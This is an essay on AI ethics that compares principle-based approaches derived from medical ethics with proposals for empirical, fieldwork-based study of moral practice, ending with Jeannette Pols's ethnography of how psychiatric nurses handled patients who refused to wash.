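# Empirical Ethics and AI: Studying How Values Work in Practice alongside Ethical Principles

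## What principle-based AI ethics offers and where it stops

AI ethics is the study of how people should build, govern and use artificial intelligence. Most of its public output is principle-based, meaning it derives guidance for AI systems from a short list of general values, such as fairness, privacy and transparency. Empirical ethics combines reasoning about what is good or right with the study of actual moral practice, which is what people in a particular setting treat as good and how they act on it. Helm and Gerlek have proposed adding this kind of study to AI ethics. Whether AI ethics needs it depends on what the principles already do and where people who accept them still lack guidance.

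### From medicine to AI

The lists of AI principles have a model in medicine. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, recounts how that model came about. Western doctors long relied on professional codes in the tradition of the Hippocratic Oath. The first code of the American Medical Association, from 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and gave doctors a paternalistic duty to maximise benefit and minimise harm. Scandals then forced revisions. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on human beings, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis. Around the same time the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles of biomedical ethics:

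- Respect for autonomy: let people make informed decisions about their own lives and bodies.
- Beneficence: do good.
- Non-maleficence: avoid doing harm.
- Justice: distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly.

Philosophers call the approach principlism. Beauchamp and Childress did not expect the four principles to settle cases on their own. A user has to specify them, for example by working out what respect for autonomy requires when the patient is unconscious, and balance them when they conflict.

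Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) applied the scheme to AI in *AI4People*. They compared six existing sets of AI principles and organised their content under the four medical headings, plus a new one, explicability. Floridi and Cowls (2019) restated the proposal in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*. They define explicability as having two parts, intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). AI needs the extra principle because a patient can ask a surgeon for reasons and sue for negligence, but can do neither with a machine-learning model. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted a close variant that omitted beneficence and kept respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

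Nobody has a complete count of lists of AI ethics principles. *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) covers 84 documents, 20 from the United States and 19 from the European Union. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch had 167 in its *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* at the last update in April 2020, and closed the inventory to new entries four years later because it could no longer maintain it. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) analyses 200 documents from 37 countries and identifies 17 recurring principles. For *Mapping AI Ethics*, Gornet, Delarue and colleagues (2024) considered 730 documents and kept 436, all non-binding. They know of only one larger database, compiled by the Council of Europe. They included only English texts that an earlier review had cited, so the real number must be higher.

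### What principles do well

A short list of principles gives engineers, lawyers and patients' groups a shared vocabulary for their concerns. In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) acknowledge this benefit before criticising principles. They write that principles condense complicated issues into elements that people from different fields can understand and agree on, and provide a starting point for professional codes, standards and regulation.

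Shared words also give critics a standard to hold institutions to. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, scored 135 governments on how well they govern AI, using criteria drawn partly from a set of principles, UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. A government that has endorsed transparency will find it hard to explain to researchers why it will not list the algorithms it uses.

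Ethical principles have also shaped law. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) traces a line from early lists of fairness, accountability, transparency and privacy to the OECD's AI principles, the UNESCO Recommendation and the EU AI Act. Some developers learn from published principles. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In several of these studies, Australian developers' awareness of fairness, transparency and accountability came partly from their government's AI ethics principles.

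### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt objects more to the setting in which AI developers apply the principles than to their content. In medicine, doctors apply the four principles within a profession that provides four things AI development lacks.

Medicine has a common aim that AI development lacks. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they and their patients want roughly the same outcome, and doctors have a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put their patients' interests first. An AI company has no equivalent of a patient. It may build a system for a court or an insurer that then makes decisions about other people, while the company's fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Weighing one principle against another then becomes a contest between interests.

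Medicine also has centuries of cases, including disgraceful ones, that have produced detailed accounts of what a good doctor does. The codes of the two main computing associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams spread over several countries, and may never learn how their design decisions affected people.

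Medicine also has better-established methods for getting from a principle to a decision. Doctors on a ward seldom cite beneficence; they follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have developed and revised over decades. AI developers can use methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings the people a system affects, and their values, into the design process. But Mittelstadt notes that researchers have mostly tried these methods in universities, and that they do not show how far the finished product embodies the values discussed. Even when everyone agrees on fairness, a team still has to justify each step it takes to derive a particular rule or metric from it.

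Mittelstadt's last point is about accountability. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, but a software engineer can keep working even if the ACM expels them. The evidence he cites is fairly strong. One study found that the ACM's code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis of research on codes of conduct, most of it from outside computing, found that merely having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them.

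Hospitals have budgets and drug companies want profits, so one could object that the comparison overstates the difference between medicine and AI development. Mittelstadt concedes the likeness but calls it superficial, because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to those pressures. So the argument does not show that AI ethics chose the wrong principles. If it is right, a better list would change little, and the remedies are the ones Mittelstadt recommends: licensing for developers of high-risk systems, binding accountability, and an ethics of organisations as well as individuals. Mittelstadt also asks for case studies of AI systems in use, so that local practice can help to specify the principles.

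### Tensions between values

Whittlestone and colleagues point out that many principles are so general that nobody could reject them. Even a profession with all of medicine's institutions would face this problem. Parties with opposite politics can all promise AI "for the benefit of humanity". A pledge not to develop autonomous weapons has many dissenters because it does rule something out.

Principles also conflict. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation of its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues contrast this rule with the example of a program that diagnoses an illness more accurately than doctors do, but whose workings nobody can fully explain. Applied strictly, the rule would keep that program out of hospitals, and some patients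 would die as a result. Using the program would serve the principle of beneficence but violate explicability, and listing both principles does not settle which should take priority.

Finally, people mean different things by the same word, such as "privacy". Corrêa and colleagues cite an example from an earlier review. A 2018 Chinese white paper mentions that AI can obtain more information about people than they have consented to give, while an Indian strategy paper argues that the public must become aware enough to give effective consent. Both documents belong to the literature that reviewers count as agreeing on privacy.

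Whittlestone and colleagues therefore want the field to study tensions, by which they mean any conflict between important values where it appears necessary to give up one to realise the other. They name four that they consider central:

- using personal data to improve services, against privacy and autonomy;
- making predictions more accurate, against fair and equal treatment;
- personalising what people see online, against solidarity and citizenship;
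- automating tasks for convenience, against self-actualisation and dignity.

Some tensions are strict trade-offs, where more of one value always means less of another. Others depend on current technology and may go away. For instance, much technical research aims to make accurate models easier to interpret. Where a real trade-off remains, somebody has to choose, and Whittlestone and colleagues regard that choice as political. Cost-benefit analysis can inform the decision but cannot settle it, because the numbers often already contain value judgements. Whittlestone and colleagues also point to a lack of knowledge about how organisations actually use AI and what trade-offs different groups of affected people would accept, knowledge that philosophers cannot supply from first principles.

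### The gap in 2026

Both papers date from 2019. Mittelstadt thought stronger legal accountability was unlikely in the near term, but the EU AI Act has since become law. The Act remains something of an exception. *What Does AI Success Look Like* (2026) examined 13 AI governance instruments from bodies such as the EU, the OECD and the UN, and the Act was the only regulation among them. Adams and colleagues, whose data run to September 2025, found some commitment to responsible AI in 126 of 135 countries, but an average index score of about 35 out of 100. They found evidence that countries had carried out their active frameworks in only 55% of cases. Transparency was the strongest policy area in the index, with frameworks in 58% of countries, yet only 18% of countries required government bodies to disclose their own algorithmic systems.

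Deng and colleagues report mixed progress inside companies between 2019 and 2025. In the early studies, many developers had not thought of fairness as relevant to their work. In the later studies, developers know the vocabulary, some hold dedicated posts, and a number of firms routinely test for bias. But more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and more than 100 find that the tools and guidelines are too abstract to apply. Developers in one study tried to make a model fair by deleting the column that recorded people's sex, ignoring long-established findings in fairness research. These figures show how many papers mention a problem, not how serious it is. The most common method was the interview, so much of the evidence is what developers say about their own workplaces.

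Still, the two complaints need different remedies. If a manager will not pay for an evaluation, a subtler understanding of fairness will not help, but regulation probably will. Developers in several of the studies won support for ethics work by pointing to legal risk. If a team has the time and the will but cannot tell what fairness requires of a hiring tool or triage system, research into hiring or triage might help a good deal. The case for empirical ethics rests mainly on the second situation.

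Companies sometimes benefit from the gap between their ethical principles and their practice. Critics call this ethics washing. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, apply the term to cases where ethics serves as a reputational asset but binds no one. They searched 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between 2015 and mid-2025 and found some form of the word "ethics" in 16. In 2024, the company's articles used "ethics" 7 times and "safe" or "safety" 687 times. These counts show that OpenAI prefers the vocabulary of safety, but they are weak evidence of ethics washing, since a firm that hardly mentions ethics is not using the word to improve its reputation. To establish ethics washing, one would have to compare the company's safety promises with its conduct.

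Not every gap between principles and practice comes from insincerity. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) point out in *Beyond the principle-practice gap* that people can share a commitment but understand differently what it requires.

### Three people who want transparency

Suppose a hospital installs a program that scores each patient's risk of kidney failure. A doctor, a patient and the hospital's safety officer all say the program must be transparent.

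The doctor on the night shift wants to see within seconds which blood results raised a score, so she can decide whether to believe it. The patient, who does not care about blood results, wants someone to tell him that a program had a part in his treatment and to name a person he can object to. The safety officer wants a permanent record of every score and every time a doctor overrode one, so she can trace a mistake months later. It may not be possible to give all three what they want, because the doctor may stop overriding scores she distrusts if the record exposes doctors to blame.

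Descriptive ethics is research into what people believe is right, without judging whether they are correct. A descriptive study of this hospital would report the three views and perhaps how many staff hold each. If most doctors preferred not to tell patients about the program, the study would record that preference without endorsing or condemning it.

Normative questions concern what people ought to do or value, such as which kinds of transparency the hospital owes and to whom. A philosopher might argue that respect for autonomy gives the patient a right to know about the program even if he never asks, and a survey of doctors would not refute that argument.

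Empirical ethics combines observation of practice with moral reasoning. A researcher might spend some weeks on a hospital ward and notice that doctors rarely open the screen that explains an AI program's scores. When a score looks odd, they ring a colleague in the laboratory who knows how the program tends to go wrong. The hospital then has to consider protecting time for these calls, which may do more for transparency, as the doctors understand it, than a better screen would. To recommend this, the researcher also needs the premise that doctors ought to be able to question a score, because no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone. Philosophers call this the is-ought gap.

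## The proposal to study moral practice as well as principles

### From medical ethics to AI ethics

AI ethics took both its principles and the proposal to study practice from medicine. In 1984 the sociologist Renée Fox and her colleague Judith Swazey sharply criticised bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. They had done fieldwork in China on "medical morality", partly to gain a cultural perspective on American bioethics. According to *Reflective Empiricism and Empirical Animal Ethics*, they thought bioethicists relied too heavily on logical reasoning and universal rules and left no room for values and relationships.

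Hoffmaster (1992), in *Can Ethnography Save the Life of Medical Ethics?*, makes a similar complaint about medical ethics and proposes ethnography as a remedy. Ethnography is prolonged observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews. Many people in medical ethics regarded their work as "applied ethics", which meant applying a philosophical theory to a problem in health care, such as when to withdraw treatment. Hoffmaster argues that this model is both flawed and an inaccurate description of what medical ethicists do. He thinks the strength of their work is the close analysis of particular cases and the circumstances that produce them, and that ethnography would give them more of this. He also wants moral theory to respond to what the ethnographers find.

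Bioethicists took up empirical research. *An update on the “empirical turn” in bioethics* cites a search of the medical database PubMed by Sugarman, Faden and Boyce, who found that empirical work made up 8% of ethics publications in 1980–1984 and 16% in 2000–2005. Borry and colleagues attribute the growth to dissatisfaction with abstract philosophy, ethicists' growing involvement in clinics, and the rise of evidence-based medicine in the 1990s. But Sugarman and colleagues counted any direct use of social science methods on a bioethical question, so a postal survey of doctors' opinions counts as much as a year of observation on a ward. The figures also don't measure how often a finding changed anyone's moral conclusion.

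In AI ethics, similar calls came soon after the first lists of principles. Stamhuis (2021), in the short workshop paper *Another ingredient for good AI praxis*, accepts that the field has reached some consensus on principles but compares them to an architect's guidance without construction specifications. Stamhuis argues that researchers should supplement deduction from principles by studying the place where an AI system will be used, including the norms that already exist there. A hospital, for example, has confidentiality law, professional codes and unwritten habits about who may question whom. An AI system will change some of these norms, and the norms will affect how staff use the system. Stamhuis would therefore supplement the usual empirical methods by mapping the applicable law and studying the ethics people already have. The paper is a plan for research and reports no results.

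*The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) examines publications from the two most prominent AI ethics conferences and makes a related proposal. It describes traditional Western ethics as mainly speculative and recommends grounding AI ethics in concrete conditions.

### Attention to context

The most detailed recommendations from this period came from SIENNA, a European research project on the ethics of new technologies. Resseguier and Rodrigues (2021), in *Ethics as attention to context*, draw on the ethics of care, a school of moral thought that began with Carol Gilligan's work in the 1980s and focuses on relationships and particular situations. Care ethicists hold that principled ethics neglects context by design. Resseguier and Rodrigues give the example of John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules for society without knowing their own race, gender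 or wealth. They accept that this impartiality has value, but worry that it hides harms that depend on context. For instance, people on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk label the data that AI systems learn from, for very low pay and without social security. Someone who only tests the finished system for fairness will not notice these working conditions.

A defender of principles could reply that justice covers underpaid workers. That seems right, and it narrows the criticism to how people used the lists of principles. The lists included justice, but the people using them did not look at who was doing the labelling. Research could correct this without changing the lists.

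Resseguier and Rodrigues also want developers to be able to work out the right course in their own situation, rather than have ethicists decide for them from a distance. They call this ability "normative capacity", after the philosopher Georges Canguilhem. An employee of a large technology company had warned the project about ethicists "coming on high horse". They cite a survey in which 79% of technology workers thought it important to consider the consequences of new technologies for people and society, and 81% of those in AI wanted more opportunities to assess the impact of their products.

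Most of the proposal's recommendations are practical. Ethicists should work with social scientists, companies should assess the impact of their systems before, during and after deployment, and governments should protect whistle-blowers. Developers should consider not building a system at all if its problems are severe and hard to mitigate. Everyone in AI should also watch for the "privilege hazard", Klein and D'Ignazio's name for the difficulty that people in privileged positions have in noticing oppression. This hazard makes it harder to trust developers' judgement, since AI developers are mostly well educated and well paid. Another recommendation, to engage with the communities that AI systems affect, therefore seems essential, because somebody outside the company has to be able to correct the developers.

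### Helm and Gerlek's third model

Helm and Gerlek published a more ambitious version of the proposal in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society* in 2026. They write from the perspective of science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce science and technology and how both shape society. STS scholars have long studied biology, medicine and statistics in this way. Helm and Gerlek apply the same methods to AI ethics and describe a tension between two approaches.

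In the vertical approach, ethicists state principles and use them to judge AI systems from above and from outside. In the horizontal approach, developers work from within, looking for risks in a system and reducing them while they build and install it. Suppose a school buys a program that marks essays. An ethicist taking the vertical approach would start from the principle of fairness and ask whether the program meets it. A team taking the horizontal approach would compare the marks of different groups of pupils, correct any bias and document the tests. Both could finish without asking the teachers what marking is for, or whether the school needs the program.

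Helm and Gerlek propose a third model, which combines empirical research on local lifeworlds with explicit value commitments. A lifeworld is the everyday world as the people in it experience it. They describe the move to this model as four shifts, which the imaginary school can illustrate:

1. From top-down reasoning to empirical grounding. A researcher would begin by watching teachers mark, as the ethnographer Jeannette Pols has watched nurses at work. She might see a teacher give a struggling pupil a slightly generous mark to keep him writing. A test of the program's accuracy would treat that mark as an error.
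2. From abstract principles to situated orders of worth, which are shared standards that people use to justify what they value. The exam board may call a mark fair if any other examiner would have given it. The teacher may call it fair if it reflects how far the pupil has come. The researcher would study both standards before settling on a definition of fairness.
3. Working across scales by attending to "assemblages of concern". An assemblage is a loose combination of people, machines, rules and materials. The school's program may depend on data labellers abroad and on a data centre that needs water. *An Elemental Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses local resistance over water, calls for qualitative studies of the communities along AI's supply chain, because water means different things in different places.
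4. From mitigating risk to cultivating "technologies of hope". The school could reduce the program's errors without ever questioning its purpose. Teachers and pupils might prefer a program that comments on drafts and never gives a mark, and researchers could help them design one.

Working across scales is probably the hardest of these to carry out. One person can observe a staff room for a term, but following the program to the labellers and the data centre would take several teams, and companies would have little reason to let them in. Technologies of hope raise a different problem because people hope for incompatible things. Some parents may want a program that ranks pupils precisely, while their children would rather not be ranked. Observation can reveal the conflict, but the researcher needs some value commitment to say what the school should do.

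### How the proposal changed

Helm and Gerlek's article is milder in its criticism than their September 2025 preprint, *Empirical AI Ethics Reconfiguring Ethics towards a Situated, Plural, and Transformative Approach*. In the preprint, they write that mainstream AI ethics "fails" to account for the situations of the communities AI affects, while in the article they write that it "often fails" to do so. They also write in the preprint that the vertical and horizontal approaches both "fall short", but in the article they grant that these approaches are relevant as well as limited.

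The preprint proposed three shifts: empirical grounding, pluralisation and technologies of hope. Pluralisation meant moving beyond Western-centric frameworks towards many ways of knowing and of understanding what exists. The article keeps the first and last shifts but replaces pluralisation with orders of worth and work across scales. This changes which differences a researcher is likely to look for. The exam board and the teacher in the example appeal to different orders of worth although they live in the same town, so the article applies more readily than the preprint to disagreements within one culture, but it no longer gives non-Western thought a shift of its own.

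Helm and Gerlek also added the explicit value commitments to their summary of the model. The addition matters because of how they had introduced empirical AI ethics before. Helm (2024), in *CFP Cambridge Forum for AI*, circulated a call for papers for a themed issue that the two were editing. According to the full call in Cambridge Forum on AI: Culture and Society, empirical approaches "do not determine a priori what is good and right". Researchers ask what affected communities find desirable or undesirable, and challenge dominant tools and institutions by comparing them with alternatives. (Confusingly, the call uses "horizontal" for this empirical approach, while the preprint and the article use it for reducing risk from within.)

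If researchers settled no moral questions in advance, they would have no grounds to object when a community agreed on something cruel. Explicit commitments give them grounds, but also mean that they have settled some questions in advance. They can hold such commitments and still learn from moral practice if their findings can change the commitments. They ought to say beforehand which commitments could change and what evidence would change them.

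### Applying, revising or replacing principles

People who want more empirical work in ethics make at least three different claims, sometimes in the same text. An example from *Evidence-based ethics?* (2005) helps to separate them. Social scientists can study whether people in a particular culture think doctors should tell a patient about a life-threatening illness. Suppose they find that most patients in one community want a relative to hear the news first. Ethicists could use the finding in three ways:

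- To apply a principle. Doctors keep respect for autonomy as it is, but start asking each patient how much they want to know and who else should be in the room.
- To revise a principle. Ethicists decide that their account of autonomy wrongly assumed a patient who decides alone, and they rewrite it to include people who decide together with their families.
- To replace principles. Ethicists stop deriving duties from autonomy. They collect cases in which doctors broke bad news well or badly, and reason from one case to the next.

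These uses need different amounts of justification. Almost everyone agrees that doctors need facts to apply a principle well. An ethicist who revises a principle because of what people do has to explain why that practice is evidence of what is right and not just of people's habits. Someone who replaces principles altogether also needs a way to recognise when a whole practice has gone wrong even though everyone in it thinks it is fine.

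Stamhuis defends only the use of empirical findings to apply principles. Mittelstadt does the same in asking for research on AI in use, as do Whittlestone and colleagues. Hoffmaster goes further. He rejects the applied-ethics model as a way of working but keeps moral theory, which he wants revised in response to findings.

van Maanen (2022) argues for replacement. AI ethicists should start from questions instead of principles, gain a detailed understanding of a problem in practice, and then look for comparable cases to learn from. Philosophers call reasoning from case to case casuistry. The usual objection is that any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others, so that one seems to need at least a rough principle to tell which similarities matter. A casuist can answer that people often recognise a cruel way of breaking bad news before they can say what made it cruel.

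It is harder to tell whether Resseguier and Rodrigues want to complement principles or replace them. They say they want to complement them, but they also call for a shift of attention away from principles and describe neglect of context as a constitutive feature of the principled approach. If that diagnosis were right, one would expect them to recommend dropping principles. They never do, so it seems fairest to accept their stated aim. Helm and Gerlek's shift "from abstract principles to situated orders of worth" also sounds like replacement, but their explicit value commitments, and their view that the vertical approach has some relevance, fit better with revision.

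### Looking beyond Western settings

In *Situated ethics*, Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025) take up the concern that Helm and Gerlek's preprint listed under pluralisation. They draw on a qualitative study of digital ethics around the world to argue that people in different places give different meanings to supposedly universal principles, such as privacy, accountability and transparency. Designers and policy-makers need to know these meanings before they can turn the principles into AI systems and rules. Mager and colleagues recommend community-led processes and co-design, in which the people who will live with a system help to design it.

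Ethicists have often kept their distance from the social sciences. *Empirical Ethics*, an extract from a dissertation on AI ethics, attributes this partly to a fear that attention to social context will lead to relativism, the view that right and wrong depend on the society one lives in. Mager and colleagues try to avoid relativism by upholding universal human rights, so that nobody can defend discrimination or abuse of power as a cultural value. They have good reason to do so, because the people of a country seldom agree on its values. For example, a government may announce that its citizens care little about privacy while journalists there encrypt their messages.

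Mager and colleagues say the meaning of principles such as privacy varies, but privacy is also a human right. If its meaning could vary without limit, a government could define the right so narrowly that it ruled out nothing. Their position therefore needs a core meaning of privacy that holds everywhere, with local research filling in the rest. On this reading, they use findings mainly to apply principles. The size of the core would have to be argued separately for each principle, and fieldwork alone will not settle it.

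### Have the critics picked the right target?

Complaints that AI ethics consists mostly of principles depend partly on which publications one counts. Groen, Sharon and Becker (2026), in *An overview of AI ethics*, point out that most earlier overviews looked only at principles and guidelines. They reviewed the literature more broadly and identified three approaches. Some authors treat moral concerns as universal principles that can apply across contexts. Others study lived realities, meaning local practices and people's everyday experiences with AI systems. A third group studies power structures, meaning the cultural, political and economic conditions under which companies and governments develop AI. So a good deal of the research that critics ask for already exists. If this division is right, fewer studies connect a nurse's experience of an AI system with the economics of the company that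 sells it, as Helm and Gerlek's assemblages are supposed to do.

Ratti (2025), in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, makes the stronger objection that many critics fault one kind of work for not pursuing the goals of another. He calls the three kinds "ethics and AI," "ethics in AI," and "ethics of AI." In "ethics and AI," scholars compare a system's behavior and purpose with values that society already holds. Most principle-based work belongs here. In "ethics in AI," computer scientists and philosophers change the system itself, for example its training data or the fairness metric it has to satisfy. In "ethics of AI," researchers study how AI systems and communal practices shape each other. Ratti takes the idea of a communal practice from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who meant a cooperative activity, such as medicine or chess, with its own goods and standards of excellence.

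Critics often say that AI principles are meaningless because they are too abstract to put into practice. Ratti replies that these critics mistake principles, which people weigh against one another, for rules, which people follow. Principles work more like a constitution, which gives general orientation and leaves each community to develop its own standards. An engineer who needs an exact specification should look for it in "ethics in AI".

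Ratti's comparison of ethical principles to a constitution is a good answer to the complaint that they are vague. It is a weaker answer to Mittelstadt's objection that AI developers lack the institutions that turn principles into decisions in medicine. A constitution guides people because courts and legislatures interpret it, and the comparison assumes that AI developers have something similar. Ratti also accepts that ethics of AI may end in an analysis, so it would be unfair to dismiss an ethnography of a hospital ward because it does not offer a new fairness metric.

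Ratti's ethics of AI resembles Helm and Gerlek's proposal, but its standard of judgement comes from outside the practice. In his main example, the standard is Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges social arrangements by what people are really able to do and be. He applies it to a widely used program for estimating patients' health risks, which Obermeyer and colleagues investigated in 2019. The program used spending on health care as a stand-in for need, and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending reflects need only among people who can get health care. Ratti concludes that one could hardly have predicted the failure without looking at the patients' lives. The case is strong evidence for studying context, but it gives less support to revising or replacing principles, since the result is unfair by ordinary standards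 once the facts are known.

Empirical research can also become a formality. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that experts from several disciplines think research with human participants provides meaningful evidence for AI safety and ethics, but that the field undervalues it and prefers technical methods and metrics. It also warns of "human-washing", or involving participants without the rigour needed to learn from them. For example, a company that had already decided to sell the essay-marking program could interview six teachers and present quotes from the two who liked it as empirical ethics.

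## Fieldwork: observing what people treat as good

Teachers interviewed about marking may describe how they would like to mark rather than how they do, so ethnographers watch people at work as well as questioning them. Jeannette Pols, a professor of the anthropology of everyday ethics in health care in Amsterdam, has turned this kind of observation into a method for ethics. She has mainly studied nurses and their patients. Other researchers have done similar fieldwork on AI in hospitals, including on a system for detecting sepsis.

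### Four aims of empirical research in ethics

Willems and Pols (2010), in *Goodness! The empirical turn in health care ethics*, distinguish four possible aims of empirical research in ethics. One is to find out whether ethics works as a practice. In an American trial, four of seven intensive care units held monthly ethics discussions about dying patients and could call emergency consultations. The other three carried on as usual. The units with discussions gave fewer invasive life-saving treatments to patients who died soon afterwards. Willems and Pols consider this marginal as ethics research. A long lunch together might have had the same effect, and doctors who wrote to the journal disputed that such treatment is always misplaced.

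Researchers can also test moral views. Opponents of euthanasia predicted that if doctors could end a patient's life on request, they would eventually do so without a request. Dutch researchers studied euthanasia every five years, and their results repeatedly contradicted this prediction, according to Willems and Pols.

A third aim is to raise moral questions that new technology creates. Laboratories that tested for Down's syndrome by analysing all the chromosomes also found many abnormalities that nobody was looking for. Interviews with professionals and pregnant couples showed that people needed to discuss what the test was for. Its purpose could be only to let women end a pregnancy in a few well-defined cases, or also to prepare parents for a child with a milder disorder.

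The fourth aim is to find moral views and responses that people have already worked out in practice, such as a nurse's way of helping a child through a painful dressing change. Pols's own research has this aim.

Willems and Pols judge each kind of research by how much it advances the systematic study of the good, and their own kind does best by that standard. They admit that their choice of examples is not impartial, since at least one of them took part in three of the studies. The euthanasia research does better by another measure, because it tests a factual premise on which a moral argument depends.

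### How Pols works

Pols adapts her methods to what she is studying, but her studies tend to follow the same steps. She begins by choosing a practice, meaning an organised activity with its own people, tools, routines and standards of good work. She prefers ordinary ones, such as washing patients or serving coffee on a ward, to the life-and-death cases that reach ethics committees. The choice already involves a moral judgement. A researcher who studies how nurses respond to patients who refuse to eat has decided that this deserves ethicists' attention.

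Next she follows people through their routine work and notes what they do, what they say and which objects they use. She observes as well as interviews because a hoist or an alarm affects how a nurse treats a patient, but the nurse may be too used to it to mention it.

The researcher then asks people about specific acts. Willems and Pols avoid asking directly for opinions, as in "What would you consider good care?" A nurse will probably answer that question with something about respect. If the researcher instead asks why she let one patient sleep through breakfast that morning, the nurse has to give the reason she acted on, which she may never have said aloud before. Articulation means putting into words a value that people act on but seldom state.

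Pols infers from people's acts and explanations which goods they are pursuing. She starts with a deliberately loose idea of goodness, which she uses only to decide where to look. In *The particularity of dignity* (Pols, Pasveer and Willems, 2017), a hospice nurse describes how colleagues hear a patient moan, assume pain and rush off for medication. Another patient might be worrying about who will look after the cat. The colleagues' haste shows that they prioritize pain relief, and the nurse's story suggests that they should first ask the patient what matters most.

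In *Towards an empirical ethics in care* (2015), Pols uses the term "intra-normativity" for the standards of good that arise from within a practice. She describes these standards as ways of living together that the participants strive for or bring about. The participants include machines, because a machine's design also favours some ways of acting over others.

Pols then compares practices. She does not define good care in advance, so she criticises one practice by contrasting it with another based on a different notion of good care. A weakness of this method is that if every ward in a country ties confused patients to their beds, a researcher who compares those wards will find no alternative to recommend. Even when she finds a better way of working, staff elsewhere have to adapt it to their own routines and equipment.

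Finally, Pols gives the account back to the people she observed, so that they can reflect on it and perhaps change something. Willems and Pols treat these people as the experts in ethics, and professional ethicists as one voice among many. They call the account a re-scription, a term they take from Hans Harbers. It falls between a description and a prescription because it presents familiar work in new terms, so that people can see their aims and where these conflict. Critics object that this does not close the is-ought gap.

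### Patients who would not wash

*Washing the citizen* (2006; in Portuguese as *Lavando o cidadão*, 2023) is Pols's best worked-out example. Since the 1960s, reformers of Dutch psychiatry had wanted patients to live as citizens, and many nurses had come to see an interest in cleanliness as old-fashioned. But patients still needed to wash, and some refused. Pols wanted to know what kind of citizen the nurses had in mind when they dealt with a refusal. She observed nurses on the long-stay wards of two psychiatric hospitals and in five residential homes for older patients, and afterwards discussed with them what she had seen. She drew on the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot's idea of orders of worth, but she studied what people did as well as how they justified it.

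Pols identified four repertoires of washing, each a set of actions, ideals and knowledge that belong together. No repertoire was specific to a single nurse or ward, and staff often switched between them.

| Repertoire | How nurses understand a refusal | How they respond | The citizen they have in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual privacy | A personal preference or habit | Leave the patient alone, or offer a soap he likes | Someone who lives as he chooses |
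| Basic skill | A reluctance to use or learn an ability | Coach the patient and press her to wash herself | Someone who needs little help |
| Precondition | A practical obstacle to work, study or family life | Arrange for somebody to help | Someone who develops her own potential |
| Relational activity | One moment in a changing relationship | Negotiate, help, or try again tomorrow | Someone with ties to other people |

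Nurses who treated washing as private tolerated a lot of dirt. When one carer reported a daily struggle with a Mr Siegel, her team leader pointed out that he had washed once a week all his life and told her to leave him in peace. A man called Lowie went a year without washing his hair. By the time he came to the nurses with an itching head, his scalp had a thick crust with lice in it. Nurses found it hard to justify stepping in sooner unless a patient bothered other people, and one told Pols that staff often made inventive use of a legal clause about inconvenience to others. Another nurse, who could no longer stand the sight of a patient called Bill, pulled him out of bed, put him under the shower and scrubbed the crusts off his face.

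Nurses who treated washing as a basic skill believed that patients who stopped using an ability would lose it. One patient, Mrs Brisbane, said no when her nurse told her to wash her face, but then washed it herself. The nurse gave instructions from the next room and did only what Mrs Brisbane could not. This was harder work than washing her, and it often left patients less clean. Another patient, Mrs Alberts, insisted she could do nothing for herself. Her carers saw no physical disability, so they did not believe her and argued with her every morning.

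Nurses who saw washing as a precondition wanted to help patients with what came after it, such as finding a job or seeing their families again. They were happy for care assistants to do the washing. One nurse had joined a ward in a residential home hoping to train people to live independently, but most residents needed a lot of help with washing and dressing, and the nurse was considering leaving.

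In the relational repertoire, washing was one of several ways for a nurse and a patient to get on. One patient, Mrs Smith, had heart and lung disease. She could wash herself, but it left her so exhausted that she spent the rest of the day in front of the television. After the nurses began washing her, she was hardly ever in her room. Another patient, Mr Jones, went four years without a bath. When staff once took him to the shower, he screamed because he believed they were taking him to a gas chamber, and the nurses went back to negotiating with him.

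The repertoires help to explain how conscientious nurses can disapprove of each other's care. A nurse who thinks of washing as a skill would say that Mrs Smith's carers were making her dependent. Mrs Smith's carers would reply that they had given her back her afternoons. This is contestation, meaning disagreement over which value matters in a situation or over what a shared value requires. Pols points out that nurses in the first three repertoires all value autonomy, but they mean different things by it: being left alone, doing things for oneself, and choosing what to become. A policy of respecting autonomy would not resolve their disagreement.

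Pols ultimately prefers the relational repertoire. She argues that the three repertoires built on autonomy prepare individuals for a community outside the hospital, require nothing of that community, and work poorly for people who behave unusually. In the relational repertoire, patients and nurses are already citizens together and work out new norms between them. Her argument is persuasive if the aim is for patients to take part in a community, which was the declared aim of Dutch policy. It is less persuasive if the main aim is to prevent skin infections, since Mr Jones went longer without washing than Lowie did. Pols's observations do not establish which aim should come first.

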